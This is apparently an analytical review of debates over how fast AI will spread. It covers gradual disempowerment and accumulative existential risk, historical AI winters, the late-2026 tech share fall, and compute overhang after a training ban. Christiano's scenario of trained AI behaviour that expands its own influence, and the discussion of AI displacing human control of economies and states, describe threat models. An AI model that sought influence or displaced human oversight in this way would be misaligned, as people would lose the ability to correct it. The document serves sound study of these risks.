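The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the wrong adopters. It says hospitals are cautious when buying a sepsis tool, but the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and individuals can open a chatbot themselves. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The surveys probably differed in their questions and respondents, and neither shows how often AI changed a patient's treatment.

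Hours of use may also be a poor measure of AI's importance. An official could base a tariff policy on a single conversation with a chatbot. The AI Futures Project thinks three groups matter most: the military, politicians and their staff, and AI companies. AI companies face little regulation, know their own products well and can use a new model immediately.

METR's findings at Anthropic strengthen this objection. The company seems to have adopted AI for its own research within a couple of years, rather than the decades that factories needed. But its product is a better model, and customers still have to fit that model into their work. The AI Futures Project replies that sufficiently advanced AI could help clear those obstacles too, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. Narayanan and Kapoor think that improving an AI's design cannot remove limits that lie outside it.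 The evidence from 2026 cannot settle this, because nobody has yet built AI as capable as the critics have in mind.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026), who writes the newsletter Conspicuous Cognition, sympathises with the sceptics but argues that their best arguments bear on AI's speed and scale, not its direction. Those arguments suggest that self-improvement will be slower, and its effects more gradual, than believers in imminent superintelligence expect. Williams considers none of them conclusive, so he wants public decisions to give real weight to the possibility that the believers are right.

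He also points to their forecasting record. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025. This counts against forecasts that capabilities would stop improving, but Narayanan and Kapoor made no such forecast. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they found it strange that readers warmed to their essay after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in 2025.

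That reaction suggests many people take "normal" to mean that nothing much will happen. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan describes a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI, and that this does not sound normal. *AI is not normal technology* attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, and includes its own writer among them. A government with many competing demands on its budget could easily take "decades" to mean that preparation can wait.

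Narayanan and Kapoor reply that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. Cars and social media changed societies in ways nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. Most observers did not expect chatbots to draw some users into delusions, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised by 2025. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the following five years was very accurate about the technology but, as he has acknowledged, mostly wrong about its social effects. Institutions therefore have a harder job than if they could prepare for a known list of problems. Narayanan and Kapoor say *AI as Technology* might have been a better title, except that it would not have signalled their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence.

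The explanation clarifies what they meant, but officials may still use the word differently. They argue for spending on resilience now, before most of the harm has occurred, and a reassuring title makes that spending harder to argue for.

### Time without the means to use it

American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the consequences of failing to modernise it have become obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to show how slowly institutions adopt useful technology. The example also shows that institutions can have decades of notice and still fail to prepare.

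In his World Bank talk, Narayanan said there was work to do to prepare for catastrophic risks, but "we're on track". The 2026 reply to Thompson, however, calls the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. It notes that federal officials had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers.

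The authors attribute this to what resilience requires. Congress must pass laws and provide money, agencies must cooperate, and someone must get warnings and practical help to thousands of schools, hospitals and small businesses. Decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made the federal government bad at this. But a president can restrict a handful of AI companies with a single order, and the public may enjoy seeing the burden fall on the companies that created the risk. Governments may therefore end up restricting AI companies, the policy Narayanan and Kapoor consider more brittle, because it is easier to carry out.

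People can support resilience without accepting their forecast. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) makes resilience and risk management central to a competitive national AI strategy. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan are unsure how much automated research will speed up AI, but they favour some preparation because the possible harm is serious. DNA screening and better hospital security would be useful whether AI took three years or thirty to transform the economy.

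Governments also need protection in case the forecast is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if their forecast is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They are turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. Such a system would help only if some agency had the authority and staff to act on its warnings.

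If AI spreads slowly through medicine, a hospital has years to decide how to use AI to treat patients. But it needs to secure its computers sooner, because attackers can use the same AI now. If the hospital has no money for security staff until the next budget, it is exposed until then.

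## Gradual disempowerment and the slow build-up of harm

Slow diffusion gives people time to adapt to AI, but they could adapt in ways that leave them with less and less influence over their own societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this loss could end in catastrophe, with people unable to direct the economy or the state, or perhaps even to obtain the necessities of life. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow path to catastrophe, in which many moderate harms weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

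### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that modern economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want. This is partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

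Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of national output has gone to labour for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and customers can afford it because they too are paid for their work. If AI did most of the work, most of the money would stop going to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved to other work, but that would not be possible if AI could do the new work too.

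Wages might give little warning of disempowerment. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over a growing share of tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. People could therefore grow richer for years while their share of economic power shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Disempowerment becomes absolute if AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people cannot afford necessities even though the economy looks wealthy.

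Owning shares in AI companies might not be enough for people to keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that ownership is not enough when technology changes quickly. English landowners entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. But they did not starve, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they can lose their livelihoods.

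Culture depends on people in a similar way. Harmful beliefs can spread widely, but a belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community. This limit weakens if AI systems can create ideas and pass them on. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes produced a volatile, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Users can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models with a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

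Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives rulers a reason to educate people and share power with them. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded largely by income such as oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and political scientists call their countries "rentier states". Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could make any government less dependent on its citizens by supplying its revenue, administrators and security forces.

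The comparison does not show that citizens lose their rights whenever a government stops needing their money. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, and pensioners keep a good deal of political influence after they stop working because they vote. These cases suggest that legal rights can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them. But Norway still needs workers and soldiers, and working people still run the courts and elections that protect pensioners. Nobody has tested whether rights would survive if AI did those jobs too.

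### Why one institution might not correct another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that when one part of society fails, another will correct it. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains both, but influence between institutions can also make matters worse. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could similarly use some of the profit to oppose rules that protect them.

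A successful correction can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This replaces the lost wages, but citizens who used to finance the government now depend on it. If a later government wanted to cut the payments, citizens could not threaten to strike or withhold their taxes. Similarly, a government that restricts AI-generated propaganda to protect its citizens gains more power over what they can read.

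The same pressures affect every institution at once. A company that insists on human approval for each decision may lose business to a faster competitor, and a country that limits AI may fear falling behind its rivals. People as a whole could lose influence even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think that making individual systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

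Paul Christiano made an earlier version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected machine learning to make people much better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to a slow catastrophe if what they measured drifted away from what they cared about. A police force, for example, might use AI to reduce the number of crimes people report without preventing any. Christiano also thought training could produce patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, come to dominate a system and then cause a sudden breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slow decline, but they argue that ordinary competition between people would be enough to cause it, even without AI that seeks influence.

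Kulveit and colleagues propose several responses. Statisticians could measure AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, or tax AI revenue and use the money to keep people involved in important sectors. But they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it. They say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

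### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, divides existential risks from AI by how the catastrophe comes about. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or irreversible decline. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

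| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent AI | Many AI systems, each doing limited harm |
| Spread | Rapidly through most of society | Through particular sectors, whose troubles make one another worse |
| Course | Fast and in one direction | Slow, with partial recoveries, until a shock causes collapse |
| Oversight | Central control of the most advanced AI | Many regulators who watch different sectors and share what they find |

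Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Criminals break into homes through connected appliances. People can no longer tell real recordings from fake ones, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

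The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse after the blackouts, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to believe the authorities, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In this scenario the attack does so much damage because of what happened in the years before it. A society with solvent banks and trusted public information might get through the same blackout. An inquiry that looked only at the attack would recommend better security for power grids, which would be useful but leave the other weaknesses in place for the next shock. Kasirzadeh argues that specialists make a similar mistake when they treat social harms, such as surveillance or job losses, as separate from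 existential risk.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that society could not recover. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the global disruption from COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why it would be permanent. Trade and travel resumed after the pandemic. She acknowledges that researchers still need to build and validate models of how such harms reinforce one another. Her paper also allows for a milder version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harm leads to a catastrophe that humanity survives. That version needs much less evidence and would still justify watching for harms that add up.

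### Whether people notice gradual change

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils. The story isn't true of frogs, but climate researchers have tested whether something like it is true of people.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly Americans stop commenting on unusual temperatures. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted each county's weekly tweets about the weather. They compared these counts with 15 years of local temperatures, measured against the average for the same week in 1981–1990. Some places and seasons had warmed more than others since then, so the researchers could see whether people reacted less to unusual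 temperatures they had already lived through.

People tweeted more when the weather was unusual for the place and season, but the effect wore off. In cold weather, residents no longer found the cold remarkable once their county had been 3°C below its reference temperature for more than five consecutive years. Humid heat seemed to lose its novelty even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. The results suggest people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier.

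People did not get used to the discomfort of extreme temperatures. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures still worsened it after five to ten years of exposure. In Kerlin's *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, Moore says such temperatures still make people "miserable, but they stop talking about it".

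A moving standard like this can hide a slow change, however large it becomes. Suppose a town warms by 0.05°C a year, and its residents compare each year with the average of the years from two to eight years before. After 40 years the town is 2°C warmer, but residents find it only 0.25°C warmer than they expect, just as they did 30 years earlier. If the town warmed ten times faster, they would find it 2.5°C warmer than they expect. People who judge this way react to the rate of change rather than the total change.

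The way evidence is presented also affects how serious a gradual change seems. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) showed 799 Americans a graph about a fictional town with cold winters. Half saw the town's average winter temperature each year from 1939 to 2019, and half saw whether its lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both graphs. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, and those who saw the temperature graph rated it at 6.6, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. In a smaller experiment with data from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

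A further experiment with 398 people suggested one reason. Among those who saw a lake graph, 73% said the data contained a point where the pattern clearly changed, compared with 56% of those who saw a temperature graph, although both kinds of data had changed at a constant rate. People who believed they had seen a sudden shift also thought climate change had affected the town more.

These experiments do not support the strongest version of the frog story. People who saw the temperature graph still rated the impact well above the middle of the scale, and in another test, people who saw either graph gave higher ratings than people who saw no climate data. Participants recognised a gradual change when shown eighty years of it in a single sitting. But Liu and colleagues point out that people normally experience the climate a little at a time, and that yes-or-no graphs might become less striking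 with repeated exposure.

The climate evidence makes it plausible that people would get used to a gradual loss of influence, but AI is changing much faster than the weather. ChatGPT did not exist in late 2021, so people in late 2026 who compare the present with five years earlier should notice a great deal of change. AI also causes accidents and scandals, and Moore and colleagues think people may be slower to get used to acute events, such as storms and floods, than to changes in average temperature.

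Other differences make a loss of influence harder to notice. Extreme weather makes people unhappy, but each step towards disempowerment might bring them a cheaper service or a more patient companion. Anyone can check temperature records, but there is no agreed measure of human influence, so nobody can yet draw the equivalent of the lake graph. Governments could start by recording the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone who is refused benefits by an automated system can still get a human official to reconsider. Because such records can make a gradual change look sudden, Liu and colleagues recommend showing them alongside continuous data.

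### Jobs that employers never filled

American office work may be an example of harm that builds up without a single event causing it. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that a former commerce secretary co-founded. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than if the number had kept growing as it did in 2005–2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

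The researchers say employers never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off. This makes the loss hard to see. When a company dismisses a thousand people, those people know what happened, and journalists can report it. A graduate who applies for fifty jobs and gets none cannot tell whether they would have found work a few years earlier. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022* (Gioino, 2026) reports that graduates in subjects exposed to AI have ended up working in shops and restaurants.

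Surveys can miss this kind of loss too. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement that they connected with AI. The low share of reported job losses is encouraging, but the question about lost jobs could not capture jobs that employers never offered.

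The harm could also grow later. In the year to June 2026, the proportion of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Beginners learn by doing routine work, so if AI does that work, fewer people will gain the experience needed for senior jobs, including the judgment to check AI's output. Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies and workers will invest less in human skills once they expect AI to replace workers, which would make replacement more likely.

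How much of the shortfall AI caused is very uncertain. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring surge as other possible causes. The size of the shortfall also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. If other causes lowered annual white-collar employment growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point after 2019, they would account for the whole shortfall.

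The fall in entry-level job advertisements is better evidence, because it comes from comparing industries that use AI heavily with the rest of the economy. But technology companies are among the heaviest users of AI, and many also hired too many people during the pandemic. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, says new research has strengthened the case that AI is affecting graduates, but that the correction in technology hiring is still part of the explanation.

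*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using records of actual AI use. After 2023, real wage growth declined by 6.7% in the occupations that used AI most, but the paper found no detectable effect on employment. The lowest earners were affected most and the highest earners saw no significant effect, which does not fit easily with a crisis of office work.

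Researchers noticed the white-collar shortfall within about three and a half years of the start of the decline, but they could not establish its cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. Lower interest rates might bring back jobs that expensive borrowing had eliminated, but they would do much less for beginners whose tasks AI had taken over. If a government waits until economists agree on the cause, a generation of graduates may have missed their first years of training.

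### Conflict and the social singularity

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the gradual scenarios from Kulveit and colleagues and from Kasirzadeh show societies sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He says they include only feedback that makes the harm worse and ignore the negative feedback that could slow or reverse it. In his view, they treat technology as the force that drives history and people as spectators.

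Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, the political effect of job losses depends less on whether AI caused them than on whom the public blames. Voters might turn against AI companies long before economists explain the shortfall in white-collar jobs.

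People also organise against new technologies. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage models by contaminating their training data. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

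AI would also spread differently in different places. The European Union has strong traditions of worker protection and market regulation, while the Chinese government can control the use of AI and what people hear about it. American companies have more freedom and great influence over lawmakers. Jedlička therefore doubts that the whole world would follow the same path to disempowerment. Early decisions can also have lasting effects, as when the British Parliament settled a long dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846.

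Personal relationships with AI could divide people further. Some may become attached to AI companions or to machines that helped to raise them, while others may resent systems that watch them or tell them what to do. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", including people whose jobs depend on the industry, opposing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence because of AI.

From this he develops the idea of a social singularity, a sudden break in how society works that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. It begins when people's reactions go beyond protest or slow regulation and become powerful enough to change how developers build AI, how organisations use it or how governments control it. This could happen before a technological singularity, or without one. Predictions of superhuman AI could lead people to stop the research, which would make the predictions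 false, or the warnings might fail and the technology might arrive anyway.

Jedlička does not claim to have listed every relevant social force, and he offers no systematic method for turning these forces into scenarios. He thinks the timing of a social singularity would be hard to predict, as it has been for revolutions. Events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. If the authorities suppressed an uprising, they could end up more firmly in power.

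### How much of the argument survives

Jedlička argues convincingly against the idea of a smooth and uniform decline. Kulveit and colleagues explain why attempts at correction might fail, but they do not show that opposition would be too weak to matter. Their claim that disempowerment would be global also depends on competition forcing every country to follow the others. If AI raises output as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a country could keep people in charge of important decisions for years at a modest cost, and others could learn from its example.

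The critique weakens Kasirzadeh's argument less, because resistance can add to the harm. Her paper describes a cycle in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Riots and sabotage could also weaken the trust and public services that a society needs to survive a shock. Some of the conflict that Jedlička expects might therefore make an accumulative catastrophe more likely, although strikes and elections that led to better rules could reduce the risk.

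The idea of a social singularity is harder to assess, because Jedlička does not say how strong a reaction must be to count as one. Still, it describes a danger that forecasts of AI capabilities would not cover. If unrest depends on what people expect, it could break out even if AI progressed slowly or stalled, and a government that had prepared only for more capable AI would not be ready for it.

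Jedlička's historical examples are also compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' central claim that people have influence because others need them. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers could bargain because studios needed scripts, and a strike would achieve much less against a studio that could make films without them. Workers could still vote and might persuade a government to protect them, but they would have lost one of their main ways to pressure an employer.

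Resistance would therefore be most effective early, when the harm is still small and its cause uncertain, but people are also least likely to agree then that they need to resist. A union that negotiates over AI while its members are hard to replace may win terms it could not get ten years later.

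## Stalled progress in past AI winters and in an investment bust

A stall in AI progress would give unions, regulators and safety researchers more time before stronger systems arrived. But they would need money and public interest to use that time, and a stall can reduce both. AI research has had two "AI winters", periods when funders lost patience after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. The first is usually dated to the mid-1970s and the second to the years after 1987.

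### The Lighthill report and the cuts of the 1970s

Early AI researchers expected rapid success. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of their predictions in the original sources. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and it did not require specific results.

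In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his review and comments from four other scientists. Lighthill approved of research on industrial automation and of computer models that helped to explain the brain. He saw much less value in work meant to connect the two, especially building general-purpose robots. He wrote that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, yet respected scientists were still telling him in 1972 that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

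His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider as its problems become more realistic. If a game offers 30 choices at each move, for example, a program that looks ten moves ahead has to consider about 590 trillion sequences. A computer a thousand times faster could look only two moves further. Programs avoided this obstacle only when people gave them detailed knowledge of a particular problem, and those programs were of little use for other problems.

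The council had its own reasons for wanting a critical report. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered the supposedly independent review from the start, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's concerns about cost. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) and says the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI research.

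According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. The computer scientist Roger Needham largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, but in 1982 he co-wrote a report recommending significantly more staff and equipment for Edinburgh.

The United States spent about $20 million on machine translation before it stopped funding the work after a damning review in 1966. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military purpose, and the following year the agency cancelled a speech-recognition contract worth $3 million a year.

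Haigh doubts that this amounted to a winter. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report appeared and 3,500 by mid-1978. The American cuts fell hardest on a few famous laboratories, whose people were the most likely to write memoirs. The episode is therefore better evidence of how quickly a government can dismantle a research programme than of what happens when a whole technology stops improving.

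### The collapse of expert systems

The boom of the early 1980s was built on expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford claimed a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of highly skilled professionals. The best-known expert system, XCON, turned customers' orders into manufacturing plans for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its first version had 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

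Companies were investing about $1 billion a year in the technology by 1985, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). Governments also invested because they feared Japan, which had announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. In 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) started a large programme, promising Congress military applications such as self-driving vehicles.

At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the vehicles failed, every start-up closed, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Some of his colleagues were already calling this possibility an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's account of the collapse, concludes that events had largely matched McDermott's description by the end of the decade.

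The market for Lisp machines, specialised computers for running AI software, failed in 1987. Cheaper general-purpose computers had caught up with them, and an industry worth half a billion dollars largely disappeared within a year. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle.

Expert systems themselves also disappointed their buyers. They could not learn, and they gave unreliable answers at the edges of their knowledge. Companies that had bought them to replace scarce specialists then had to hire other specialists to maintain them. By 1989, DEC employed 59 technical staff for maintenance, which few companies could afford. Senator points out that even a good system might save little, because a task such as medical diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job.

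The losses were uneven. The four best-known companies that specialised in building expert systems survived until at least the late 1990s, but none exists today. In *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh reports that attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. He found no sign that established professors left the field in large numbers, but grants became harder to win, which left fewer places for graduate students and young researchers.

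Research became more varied in these years because the old methods had lost their prestige. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published a way to train neural networks with several layers, when leading AI textbooks dismissed or ignored such networks. Researchers developed the idea mostly outside the famous AI laboratories, and it became the basis of the boom that began in the 2010s.

### One failed prophecy or many

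Muehlhauser found only one period, from 1956 to about 1973, that clearly fits the common account of these episodes. In that account, researchers repeatedly predict human-level AI and fail to build it.

Later writers have exaggerated the field's optimism even in that period. They often cite a 1970 *Life* magazine article that quotes Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains obvious errors, such as calling the computing pioneer Alan Turing "Ronald". A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of what the field believed. Only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

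The excitement of the 1980s was mainly about useful programs for narrow tasks. Muehlhauser examined a collection of published forecasts that contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating computer power, not on enthusiasm about expert systems. The history therefore includes one large failed prediction of human-level AI and, separately, a product that failed to sell. A single failed prediction is weak evidence about forecasts made fifty years later with different technology, although it can damage forecasters' credibility for a long time.

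The same study suggests that experts' attention to AI's dangers faded in the 1970s. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994. After 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within a few decades. Muehlhauser knew of no survey between 1972 and 2005 that asked experts when to expect it. In the 1990s a close-knit group of futurists, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, began discussing AI's dangers on internet mailing lists, outside the laboratories that would have to act on any conclusions.

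This evidence is indirect, because Muehlhauser counted forecasts rather than safety research. But scientists who don't expect human-level AI in their lifetimes have little reason to study how to control it, and their funders have even less reason to pay for such work.

Critics in the 1960s might have helped the field prepare for disappointment. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons. But AI researchers hardly responded, and when they did, they often misrepresented his argument.

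### The fall in share prices in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, investors began to worry about another bust. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reports that this left the index nearly 12% below its record of 6 October. Nvidia's shares fell 9% that day, and shares in its rival Advanced Micro Devices fell 17%. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

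The November fall in tech stocks came two days after the Democrats won the midterm elections. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) connects the drop with voters' opposition to data centres. Investors also worried about borrowing, construction delays and whether spending on AI would pay off (The Korea Times, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). In 1987 buyers had turned away from products that disappointed them, but some of the fears of 2026 were about politics and could come true even if AI kept meeting its customers' expectations.

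AI capabilities had not stalled. METR had just concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Nvidia expected its sales to rise again in the following quarter. Share prices can fall in a day because they reflect what investors expect companies to earn over many years, but developers train their next models on chips they have already installed.

A lasting fall could still slow progress later by making it harder to pay for new data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the capacity the United States expected to add in 2028. Companies that rely on borrowing would probably suffer first. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% on 5 November, and the cost of insuring the company's debt against default reached a record. A company with large profits from other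 products could keep building for longer.

Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", funding dries up and researchers avoid the term AI, as they did after 1987. In "realism", enthusiasm fades slowly while people learn what the technology does well and build it into larger systems. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did despite the crash of internet companies around 2000. So investors can lose a great deal of money on a technology that goes on to succeed.

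### How a halt can lead to a sudden jump

A simple formula shows how large an overhang of unused computing power could become. Suppose the largest training run before a halt uses an amount of computing power C, and that this amount normally grows g-fold a year. If companies go on making and buying chips at the old pace, then after a halt of n years the next run could use

C × gⁿ

Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. The table uses g = 4.5 for a ban on large training runs. For an investment bust, it assumes the computing power a developer can afford grows by only 30% a year, an illustrative figure.

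| Length of halt | Next run after a ban on training | Next run after a bust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.5 times larger | 1.3 times larger |
| 2 years | 20 times larger | 1.7 times larger |
| 3 years | 91 times larger | 2.2 times larger |

A ban leaves a larger overhang of unused computing power than a bust does, because companies can still sell access to their existing models and so have a reason to keep buying chips. In a bust, they lose the money to buy more chips or the customers to justify buying them, so chipmakers cut production and build fewer factories.

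Processors kept improving during the AI winter after 1987, even though hardly anyone wanted them for AI, because people bought computers for offices, games and the internet. AI researchers could later train neural networks on hardware that other customers had paid for. Nvidia now earns about 93% of its revenue from data centres, so a collapse in demand for AI would hit the production of advanced chips much harder than the earlier winter did.

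Even a bust could leave some overhang. If several developers failed, a surviving company or a government might buy their chips cheaply. A buyer that combined the chips of five equally large developers could do a training run about five times larger than any one of them could alone.

The same formula helps estimate the effect of a data-centre shortage. If the largest training run of 2028 used 30% less computing power than planned, it would be only about three months behind a trend of 4.5-fold annual growth. The losses UBS described would therefore cause a delay rather than a stall, unless investors responded by cutting their plans further.

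Overhang is a weaker argument against a ban than the table suggests. The training run that follows a two-year ban is no larger than the one developers would have carried out that year without it. The extra danger comes from skipping the models in between, from which people would have learned what could go wrong. That danger has to be weighed against what safety researchers and governments achieve in those two years.

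Developers might also be unable to use all the computing power at once. Equipment and training methods that work at one scale can fail at a larger one, so engineers would probably build a few intermediate models first. They could move through these stages faster than before, but individual training runs could still take months.

Chipmakers might also cut production during a long ban, as CeSIA notes, but they would have less reason to if demand for running existing models replaced demand for training new ones.

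A government could lift a ban in stages. If, after a two-year ban, it allowed the largest training run to grow tenfold each year, developers would need almost four years to return to the old trend. They would then still build some of the intermediate models, if the government could enforce the limit while companies had a lot of idle computing power.

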